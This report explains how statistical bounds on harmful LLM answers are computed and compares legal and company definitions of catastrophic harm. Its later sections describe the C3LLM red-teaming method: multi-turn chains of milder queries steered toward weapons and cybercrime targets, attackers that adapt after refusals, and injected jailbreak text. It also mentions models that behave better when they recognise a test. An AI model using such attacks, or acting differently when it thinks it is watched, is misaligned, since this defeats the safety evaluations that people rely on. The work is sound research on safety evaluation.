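# Certifying catastrophic risk from language models: which harms justify formal probability bounds

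## What a bound on harmful answers says and how it is computed

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon, and then test whether the refusals hold. A certificate is a bound on the probability of a defined event, here a harmful answer, together with the assumptions and confidence level under which the bound holds. Most certificates for language models use the confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

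Suppose a developer runs its model on 50 conversations picked at random from a large set of dangerous requests and finds no harmful answers. The developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that harmful answers turn up in at most 7.1 percent of such conversations, or about one in fourteen, but it can't claim that the model never gives one.

The claim concerns a probability because a model samples its answers. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that safety training can make the probability of a harmful answer extremely small, but that it is rarely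 exactly zero. They sampled one model on one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

The probability is thus usually above zero, so it cannot be proved to be zero. Computing its exact value is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, put the number of possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens near $10^{10000}$. According to Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, methods that verify small neural networks by reasoning about their weights fail to scale, lose too much precision on large models, and need weights that companies keep private.

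### Three meanings of "formal"

Researchers use the word "formal" for results of quite different strength.

A deductive proof about a network shows that it behaves in a certain way for every input in some region. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) offers one for guardrail classifiers, models that screen text for harm. The proof covers only the classifier's last stage and the internal numbers that reach it, and does not establish which texts produce those numbers. What it covers also depends on the examples used to build the specification. The paper gives no certificate for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, although those are the harms for which people most want one.

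Anyone who can read the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens can compute a sound bound without a confidence level. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that answer. Adding up these probabilities for the harmful answers found so far gives a lower bound, because the sum cannot exceed the true total. *BEAVER* (2025) computes sound bounds for each prompt and uses them to sort prompts into risky, safe and open. To cover a whole distribution of prompts, it still has to sample, for example, 300 prompts and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share classified as risky. The upper end of that interval does not account for open prompts that are actually risky.

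To compute a statistical bound, a tester only needs to be able to question the model and label its answers. The tester draws conversations at random, counts the harmful answers and computes an interval from that count and the number of conversations. The interval can be wrong, with a small probability that the tester chooses in advance. Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed systems. It is probably the only option for an outsider testing a commercial model without its weights or full token probabilities.

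### The debate over guaranteed safety

Testers can also hunt for failures, and developers can fix what they find. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) object that this doesn't show how many failures remain. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous certification, and Dalrymple and colleagues would put a similar burden on developers of AI systems above some threshold of risk. A numerical bound also helps a society decide what risk it will tolerate, such as how many accidents of a given size per year.

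Their proposal has three parts: a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a description of which effects are acceptable), and a verifier that checks the system against both. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, where a level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. A Clopper–Pearson bound does not reach that level, because it holds only with stated confidence. The general aim has wider support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes systems that meet their specification "with a probability that can be guaranteed".

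Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, answers that proofs hold for systems of symbols, not for the world. Engineers verified the software of the Perseverance lander before it went to Mars, but on one analysis software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proof did not reduce the rest. Biology is even harder, because predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body over years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proposals of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". No one can model in advance where a chatbot's reply will end up or what its reader will do with it, either.

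Dalrymple and his co-authors anticipated part of this problem when they asked how one would formalise the rule that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice. They concede that doing so would take a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about borderline cases of harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, similarly finds that automatically translating plain-language rules into formal logic tends to produce well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, so a proof built on them could give false assurance.

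*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, argues that guarantees can be probabilistic. A proof that some failure has at most a 1 percent probability counts as one, so absolute certainty and mere estimates are not the only options. The paper also argues that engineers can specify forbidden states without first defining everything people value, and that others can at least inspect and correct an explicit specification. Most importantly for this report, it concedes that guaranteed safety is not a promising approach to safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

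The largest practical attempt, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched under Dalrymple's leadership, has moved in a similar direction. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the original aim in 2024 was to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA revised the thesis in May 2026 and now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity.

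Certificates for harmful answers avoid much of this trouble because they are less ambitious and need no world model. They concern the event that a judge (a person, a program or another model) labels an answer harmful, which is definite enough to count. Dickson's objection therefore has little force against the arithmetic, but it still applies to the interpretation, because an interval cannot settle whether a harmful answer would help anyone hurt somebody in the world. The specification is also modest by the standards of the guaranteed-safety programme. A written rule that a black-box model interprets is at level 2 on the 0-to-7 scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for specifications.

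### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Let $n$ be the number of trials, $x$ the number of harmful answers among them, and $\alpha$ the probability of error that the tester accepts, so that $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95 percent confidence. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the probability of seeing exactly $j$ of them is $b(j,p)=\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$. As Nazeri and colleagues set them out, the lower bound $\underline{p}$ and the upper bound $\overline{p}$ solve

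$$b(x,\underline{p})+b(x+1,\underline{p})+\dots+b(n,\underline{p})=\alpha/2,$$

$$b(0,\overline{p})+b(1,\overline{p})+\dots+b(x,\overline{p})=\alpha/2.$$

Each sum is a binomial probability. The upper bound is the rate at which $x$ or fewer harmful answers would have a 2.5 percent chance. At any higher rate, a result as good as the observed one would be even less likely. The lower bound is the rate at which $x$ or more harmful answers would have a 2.5 percent chance.

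With 50 trials and no harmful answer, the lower bound is 0 by convention, and the sum for the upper bound shrinks to a single term:

$$(1-\overline{p})^{50}=0.025, \qquad \overline{p}=1-0.025^{1/50}\approx 0.071.$$

With one harmful answer in 50, the equation for the lower bound becomes $1-(1-\underline{p})^{50}=0.025$, which gives 0.0005, or 0.001 to three decimals. The upper bound solves $(1-\overline{p})^{50}+50\,\overline{p}(1-\overline{p})^{49}=0.025$ and comes to 0.106, which is half as high again as the 0.071 for no harmful answers in 50. A harmful answer on a fifty-first trial, after 50 harmless ones, would raise the upper bound nearly as much, from 0.071 to about 0.104. Both bounds are quantiles of the beta distribution, so any statistics package can compute them.

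A tester who cares only about safety can assign the whole 5 percent of permitted error to the upper bound. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) gives the formula for this one-sided version, which is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ when no events occur in $n$ trials. For 50 trials with no events, the upper bound is 0.058, compared with 0.071 for the two-sided version. The tester has to choose between the two versions before seeing the data.

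The 95 percent means that if many developers each ran 50 independent trials and computed an interval in this way, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the tested model's true harm rate. The share is usually higher than 95 percent because harmful answers are counted in whole numbers, so the method usually cannot match the permitted 5 percent error rate exactly and stays below it. The guarantee holds only if the developer fixes the number of trials in advance and reports the result whatever it is. A model with a true harm rate of 10 percent gives no harmful answers in about one of every 200 batches of 50 trials, so a developer who kept testing until that happened could publish a false upper bound of 7.1 percent.

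### How many clean trials a small bound needs

To certify an upper bound of $\varepsilon$ from trials without a single harmful answer, the developer needs $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \alpha/2$. Taking logarithms,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln 40}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3.7}{\varepsilon},$$

where the approximation uses the fact that $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The one-sided version has $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ in place of $\ln 40$, which gives the rule of thumb $3/\varepsilon$.

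| Upper bound sought | One-sided, 95% | Two-sided, 95% | Two-sided, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 368 | 528 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,688 | 5,296 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.00 million | 3.69 million | 5.30 million |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent increases the number of trials by less than half, whereas making the bound ten times smaller requires ten times as many. At one answer a minute, a human judge could label the 3,688 answers needed for a bound of one in a thousand in about 61 hours, but would need some thirty working years for a bound of one in a million. These figures assume that no harmful answer appears. A developer who wants to allow for one harmful answer has to plan for about $5.6/\varepsilon$ trials.

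The rule is useful for checking informal claims. Dalrymple and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, from which one may conclude that its failure rate "probably is less than one in a million miles". If each mile is treated as an independent trial, "probably" here means with 63 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the same record supports a bound of three failures per million miles.

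### Lower and upper bounds answer different questions

A high lower bound shows danger. If 35 of 50 answers were harmful, the interval would run from 0.554 to 0.821, which is enough to conclude that the model fails more than half the time on such conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the C3LLM framework for conversations of several turns, reports lower bounds as high as 70 percent for the worst model tested.

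A low upper bound on the rate of harmful answers supports a claim of safety, unlike a low lower bound. The developer with 50 clean trials has a lower bound of zero, but would have the same bound after a single clean trial. A model with a true harm rate of 2 percent produces no harmful answers in 50 trials 36 percent of the time. Small tests can therefore show that a model is unsafe but provide little evidence that it is safe. When harmful answers are rare, ordinary sampling is also unlikely to show that a model is unsafe, because the lower bound stays at zero until the first harmful answer appears.

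### What independence requires

The binomial formula assumes that trials are independent and that each has the same probability of a harmful answer. A certificate over a distribution of conversations therefore needs a newly sampled conversation and answer for each trial, with the same model version and settings throughout. Fifty answers to one prompt support a bound for that prompt only.

It is easy to overcount trials when a test samples both prompts and answers. Suppose the developer draws ten prompts and collects five answers to each. If the model always refuses some prompts and always complies with the others, five answers to a prompt carry no more information than one, and the test amounts to ten trials. The upper bound after ten clean trials is 0.308, more than four times the 0.071 that the developer would get by entering 50 into the formula. Attempts are also not independent when an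 attacker rewrites each prompt in response to the last refusal. The developer can correct for this by counting the whole sequence of attempts as one trial.

Some researchers build the requirement for independent samples into their tools. Lumos, a programming language for writing specifications, has sampling commands that generate independent prompts from a distribution the user defines. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) puts a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of attacks that a judge misses. It states independent sampling as a numbered assumption and uses separate examples to generate the judge's instructions and to certify the judge.

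Sampling test conversations independently does not make them representative of real use. If users ask for things that the test distribution leaves out, or if a model can recognise a test and behaves better during it, the interval remains correct for the test conversations but may be badly wrong for real ones, and running more trials does not fix this.

### How a certificate differs from an attack success rate

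Most safety evaluations report an attack success rate, which is the share of a fixed list of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. The list is not a random sample, so zero successes on 50 prompts describes only those prompts and gives no guarantee about a fifty-first, even though the result can look identical to the developer's 50 clean trials. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of evaluations that rely on fixed sequences of attack prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues, in their work on bias, point out that a published list may also have been in a model's training data.

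A certificate covers conversations that nobody has tried, provided they come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but it describes only average behaviour under that distribution. An upper bound of one in a thousand is compatible with a prompt that always produces a harmful answer, as long as the distribution generates that prompt less than once in a thousand draws. A short list of the strongest known attacks might include that prompt and expose the weakness, so such lists are still worth running. The certificate's value depends on whether the distribution gives weight to the prompts a determined attacker would use.

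## Which harms laws, companies and benchmarks call catastrophic

A certificate's probability bound is calculated the same way whether the harmful answer is an insult or help with a nerve agent, so severity has to be defined in the specification. The specification consists of a distribution over conversations and a rule for deciding which answers count as harmful. Legislators, regulators and AI companies have written definitions of catastrophic or severe harm that a developer could use for that rule. These definitions differ widely on how many people must be hurt and on whether helping a human hacker counts.

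### California and New York

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025. The text, which a database of AI legislation reproduces as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by severity and by conduct, and a risk has to satisfy both conditions. On severity, a developer's model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. On conduct, the model must do one of these things in that incident:

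- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires that the casualties or damage arise from an incident involving the listed conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead lists the casualties and the kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would make any expert-level help with a weapon catastrophic, however few people it could hurt.

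The casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people in an early California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill to the final 50 in a later one. The threshold applies only to a single incident. If a model helped people commit a thousand separate poisonings, the total would far exceed 50 victims, but no single incident would reach it.

New York has adopted almost the same definition. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the act's own definition of harm with California's "catastrophic risk". The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the original bill required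 harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A foreseeable and material risk is now enough. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's thresholds, kinds of conduct and exclusions nearly word for word.

Both laws apply only to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so they probably don't cover most of the small open models that academic researchers use to try out certificates. The laws require large developers to set and publish their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but don't supply a test for that risk themselves. In practice, then, what counts as catastrophic depends heavily on the companies' risk levels.

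Both laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that presented a low bound on petty crime as evidence about catastrophic risk might violate that rule.

### Help for a person and attacks by a model

In the California text, the weapons clause has no condition about oversight, so it covers a model that advises a person who plans and carries out everything else. The cyberattack clause covers only what the model itself does without meaningful human oversight.

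Suppose a model writes a destructive program for a criminal, who tests it, picks the targets and launches it, causing $2 billion of damage. On a plain reading, the incident falls outside the definition because the model helped with the cyberattack but did not carry it out unsupervised. Equally expert help with a chemical weapon would count if the weapon injured enough people. New York's wording leads to the same result.

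Some evidence supports a broader reading. In the California act's opening findings, the legislature names AI-enabled hacking, along with biological attacks and loss of control, as a possible catastrophic risk from misuse or malfunction. A court could take this as a sign that lawmakers also had human hackers in mind. But the operative definition is more specific than the findings, and New York's findings mention no particular kind of attack. One could also argue that a model has evaded its developer's control when a criminal talks it out of its refusals, but that seems strained because the criminal, not the model, defeated the control.

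The boundary is also vague, because the definitions in both laws don't explain "cyberattack" or "meaningful" oversight. A criminal who gives an AI agent a target in the evening and reads the results in the morning has arguably not supervised it. The clause may therefore cover some attacks that a human starts, and it will cover more as agents work longer on their own.

So a certificate that bounds how often a model writes malicious code for its user mostly covers harm that neither state calls catastrophic. To follow the statutes more closely, the tester would have to count actions, such as intrusions that an agent completes by itself in a simulated network, rather than answers. Each trial would then be a full run of the agent.

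### Information that is already public

Both states exclude the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get it in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind that underlies chatbots). An answer that repeats a textbook therefore adds no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. A judge who sees only the conversation can decide whether an answer describes something dangerous, but has to search elsewhere to learn whether the same material is already public.

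In the hard cases, it is unclear what counts as similar. A model might collect facts that are scattered over twenty papers, drop the ones that don't work and adapt the rest to the user's equipment. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because every fact is public, while a regulator could answer that no public source has the information in that form.

The exclusion partly accounts for uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the other means available to them. But it depends on whether the information is publicly accessible, not on whether a particular person could have found, understood and used it. It also doesn't count other AI models as sources, so it does not apply when the only other place to get an answer is a rival company's chatbot, even though the model being assessed may add little to what the user could already do.

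### The European code of practice

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET says they are also expected to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk themselves, rather than using a count of victims as California does, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

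The European approach is broader on cyberattacks, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* illustrates. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet both California's law and the European code. It defines cyber risk as the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious people to start. This definition covers code written for a human attacker if the attack is large enough. OpenAI puts the autonomous crimes on California's list, such as murder and extortion, under loss of control.

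OpenAI also adopts California's numbers, except that it refers to more than 50 fatalities, while the statute also counts serious injuries. The difference may have no practical effect, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example of severe harm rather than as a limit.

### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which predates these laws, sets a much higher bar. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would reach ten times California's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

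The framework tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm;
- a plausible threat model (a statement of who might cause harm, by what use of the model, with what resources and how many attempts) reaches the severity threshold;
- the outcome would not have been possible at the same scale or cost, or for the same attacker, with tools such as those of 2021;
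- the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied.

OpenAI judges that three areas meet its criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It leaves nuclear and radiological weapons in a less developed research category, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. For biological and chemical weapons, it prioritizes biological tests and also uses their results as indicators of chemical risk, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

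Each tracked area has a High and a Critical level. A model is High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. The High level for cybersecurity does not require that the model act without a human, whereas the two state laws include such a condition.

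OpenAI's levels also differ from the state laws because they use a fixed baseline of 2021. If someone published a dangerous method in 2024 and a model repeated it, the laws would exclude it as public information, but OpenAI's criterion would still count it as help that a novice could not have had in 2021.

| | California and New York | EU code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
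| Severity | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over 1 billion dollars of property damage, in one incident | Provider assesses it | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Help with a chemical or biological weapon | Yes, if expert-level | Yes | Yes |
| Help with a nuclear or radiological weapon | Yes, if expert-level | Yes | Research category only |
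| Malicious code for a human attacker | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it removes limits on scale |
| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of public opinion | No | Yes | Not a tracked or research category |

OpenAI's levels describe what a model is able to do, while a certificate describes how often it gives a harmful answer under test. A model at the High level may refuse nearly every dangerous request, and a weak model may comply with all of them without giving anyone useful help. In its examples for weapons, OpenAI's governance framework places step-by-step guidance with specific parameters in the lowest of three tiers, where a model offers little advantage over public information or only minor help to experts, yet many judges would label such an answer harmful. Some severe harms, such as AI self-improvement, don't involve a harmful answer, so a certificate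 of this kind cannot cover them.

OpenAI's definitions may change soon. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company is rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the existing Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*.

### Anthropic's moving thresholds

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The policy includes a capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and another for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent updates to both thresholds and assesses the risk that a misaligned model causes catastrophic harm without any malicious user.

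Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 26 May the company had reached version 3.3, which revised the weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". Even a change that improves the policy can limit what a certificate covers. If the judge's rule refers to a company threshold, the bound holds only for the version in force when the judge labelled the answers. A developer would have to relabel the old answers before claiming the same bound under a new version.

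### What HarmBench's categories contain

To compute a certificate, researchers need specific target queries, which are the dangerous requests that a simulated attacker tries to get answered. Laws and company policies don't supply these queries, so researchers take them from benchmarks. A common source is HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 to compare automated attacks on language models and the defences against them. The three HarmBench categories most relevant here are chemical and biological weapons and drugs, cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion, and illegal activities.

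Ten items, chosen to show the range rather than at random, illustrate how much severity varies within these categories. The four chemical and biological items cover chemical warfare agents an amateur could make, biological warfare agents an amateur could make, equipment for an illegal drug laboratory, and extracting a hallucinogen from a plant. The three cybercrime items are requests for programs that record keystrokes, collect saved passwords or disable antivirus software. The three items on illegal activities involve smuggling cash, stealing freight and disabling the tracker on a rental scooter.

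Only the two items on warfare agents could plausibly lead to an incident with more than 50 victims, and these might not qualify under California's law. An answer that merely names agents gives no expert-level help, and its content is probably already public. The drug laboratory could contribute to many deaths over time, but drugs are not ordinarily weapons, and the deaths would be spread over many incidents. The three programs could cause large losses if criminals used them widely, but a human would normally direct the attack, so it would not meet the state definitions. None of the items on illegal activities comes close to 50 victims or 1 billion dollars.

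A random sample might give a share other than two in ten, but the mixture shows that a single category can contain harms of different severity. Two models could each answer 20 percent of the chemical and biological items, one helping only with drugs and the other only with weapons, and a certificate for the category would give both the same bound. To bound catastrophic harm, testers therefore have to select each target query against a stated severity threshold and check that the judge counts only answers detailed enough to contribute to such harm.

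## How the assumed attacker changes the bound

A HarmBench item specifies what an attacker wants from a model, but not how the attacker tries to get it. One attacker might ask directly and give up after a refusal, while another might approach the subject indirectly over several turns, choosing each question based on the last answer. A certificate has to specify one such strategy as a probability distribution over conversations, and a different strategy can give a very different bound.

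The C3LLM framework, which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, bounds the probability of catastrophic harm under an assumed attacker. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes the same framework under the name QRLLM. Wang and colleagues tested six models against four simulated attackers. With the same chemical and biological targets and the same judge, the typical interval for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.554 to 0.821 against one attacker and 0.212 to 0.488 against another.

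### How C3LLM builds a conversation

For each target query from HarmBench, Wang and colleagues prepare a set of related but milder queries to send in its place, because they consider a direct request unrealistic in a conversation of several turns. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large) each name ten people or books connected with the target and write five questions about each. For a target about explosives, one question might ask what Alfred Nobel contributed to history. The researchers remove duplicates and keep 20 of the people or books at random, which leaves 100 queries per target.

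They then join these queries into a graph. An embedding model converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. They join two queries if the cosine similarity of their lists is between 0.4 and 0.8. This measure is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The lower limit keeps unrelated queries apart, and the upper limit stops the attacker from asking nearly the same thing twice.

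A simulated attacker picks five different queries and sends them in order. The model sees the whole conversation so far each time it answers. A judge, here the model GPT-4o, checks all five answers, and if any of them reveals what the target query asks for, the whole conversation counts as harmful. Write $\gamma=(v_0,\dots,v_4)$ for the five queries, $r_i$ for the model's answer to $v_i$, and $q^*$ for the target query, and let $J_{q^*}(r_i)=1$ when the judge finds that $r_i$ reveals the target. The certified probability is

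$$p=\Pr_{\gamma\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,J_{q^*}(r_i)=1\ \text{for at least one}\ i\in\{0,1,2,3,4\}\,\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the attacker's distribution over sequences of queries. Both the attacker's choice of queries and the model's choice of words are random, and $p$ covers both. The researchers run 50 conversations and compute a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of harmful ones.

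Each specification pairs one target with one attacker. The main tests use 28 chemical and biological targets and 40 cybercrime targets, so four attackers give 272 specifications per model. Testing them all takes 13,600 conversations per model, with up to 68,000 answers for the judge to label.

### Four simulated attackers

The attackers differ in how they choose the five queries:

- The random attacker ignores the graph and draws queries with equal probability. Before each one, with probability 0.2, it inserts jailbreak text, meaning instructions intended to make a model disregard its safety training. A program assembles this text at random from stock sentences.
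- The path attacker moves only between joined queries, so that each question is related to the one before. It draws the last query first and works backwards to the opening.
- The targeted-path attacker does the same, except that its last query must have a similarity of between 0.4 and 0.8 to the target query.
- The adaptive attacker starts anywhere and reacts to refusals. If the model answers, the attacker favours neighbouring queries that are at least as close to the target. If the model refuses, it favours neighbours that are further away.

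The adaptive attacker favours neighbours closer to the target after an answer and those further away after a refusal, giving favoured neighbours a weight of 2.5 and the others a weight of 1. Suppose the current query has ten unused neighbours, four of them closer to the target and six further away. An attacker who ignored refusals would move closer 40 percent of the time. The adaptive attacker moves closer with probability $4\times2.5/(4\times2.5+6)$, or 62.5 percent, after an answer, and $4/(4+6\times2.5)$, or 21 percent, after a refusal. Its choices depend on earlier responses, but the trials remain independent because each trial is a complete conversation.

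Amazon's account of Wang's work ranks these attackers from least capable (random) to most capable (adaptive), but the results don't follow that order. The table gives median 95 percent intervals for the random and adaptive attackers.

| Model | Chemical and biological: random | Chemical and biological: adaptive | Cybercrime: random | Cybercrime: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.195–0.467 |
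| Nova Premier | 0.005–0.137 | 0.005–0.137 | 0.000–0.071 | 0.000–0.071 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.028–0.205 | 0.101–0.337 | 0.086–0.314 | 0.318–0.607 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.212–0.488 | 0.146–0.403 | 0.374–0.663 | 0.393–0.682 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.554–0.821 | 0.212–0.488 | 0.721–0.935 | 0.543–0.813 |
| Mistral Large | 0.554–0.821 | 0.452–0.735 | 0.652–0.892 | 0.565–0.830 |

The random attacker, supposedly the weakest, did best against DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large in both categories, probably because it was the only one that used jailbreak text in the main tests. Each of its five queries had a 0.2 chance of containing such text, so about 67 percent of its conversations contained it at least once. When Wang and colleagues varied that chance on a single target, more jailbreak text generally raised the bounds for DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama, while those for Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss stayed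 low and flat. A comparison between the random attacker and the others therefore reflects differences in both query order and jailbreak text.

For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the order is reversed. Out of 50 conversations, the median target produced four or five harmful ones against the random attacker and 16 against the adaptive one. A tester who used only the random attacker would have greatly underestimated the model's weakness.

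Wang and colleagues attribute the adaptive attacker's success to its use of refusals, since gpt-oss refused about 20 percent of queries and Claude Sonnet 4 about 15 percent. But the targeted-path attacker, which ignores refusals, did about as well. On cybercrime, both attackers have a median interval of 0.195–0.467 against Claude. Against gpt-oss, the interval is 0.309–0.597 for the targeted-path attacker and 0.318–0.607 for the adaptive one. The plain path attacker reached only 0.123–0.371 against Claude. Steering towards the target evidently helps, but these figures give little reason to think that reacting to refusals adds much.

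The researchers noticed that models often refused a harmful query on its own but answered it in a conversation with other questions, even unrelated ones. Earlier turns also supplied context that made otherwise vague or confused answers specific to the target.

### Differences between harm categories

Claude Sonnet 4 has the same median interval, 0.001–0.106, against all four attackers on chemical and biological targets. Its cybercrime intervals against the targeted-path and adaptive attackers lie entirely above that range. gpt-oss, Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large also have higher medians on cybercrime than on chemical and biological targets against every attacker. Nova Premier is the exception, with cybercrime medians no higher than its chemical and biological ones.

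The tests don't show why the bounds are higher for cybercrime than for weapons. Developers may have trained their models more heavily to refuse weapons questions, or the cybercrime queries may look more like ordinary programming work. A working program may also be easier for the judge to recognise than a workable weapon. Whatever the cause, the higher bounds mostly concern less severe harms, because many HarmBench cybercrime items ask for common kinds of malicious program.

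Wang and colleagues attribute Nova Premier's low figures largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content, so the certificate covers the model and its filters together. Amazon makes Nova Premier, employs three of the six authors and supported the work with a research gift. According to Amazon, though, the University of Illinois researchers ran the tests, and the code is open so others can repeat them.

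The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench's illegal-activity targets. They ran 30 targets on Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss and Llama, but only the first ten on Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 because time and computing power were limited. Against the random attacker, the median interval was 0.586–0.845 for Mistral Large, 0.523–0.796 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.309–0.597 for Llama. The highest median intervals across all attackers were 0.013–0.165 for gpt-oss and 0.005–0.137 for Claude.

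The bounds for gpt-oss are lower on illegal activities than in the other two categories. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same is true of Claude. Claude's medians for illegal activities are lower than those for cybercrime, but against three of the four attackers they are equal to or slightly higher than those for chemical and biological harms. The researchers also suggest that Claude "may be acceptable" for illegal activities in their setting. An upper bound of 0.137 allows for about one harmful conversation in seven, which might be tolerable for questions about stealing freight but hardly for questions about a nerve agent.

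### What the median intervals leave out

Each figure in the table pairs the median of many lower bounds with the median of many upper bounds, so it is not a 95 percent interval. DeepSeek-R1's 0.721–0.935, for example, lies halfway between the intervals for 42 and 43 harmful conversations out of 50, because the median of 40 targets is the midpoint between the two middle values. Only the separate intervals for each target and attacker are valid certificates. To certify a rate for the whole category, a tester would have to draw a new target at random for every conversation.

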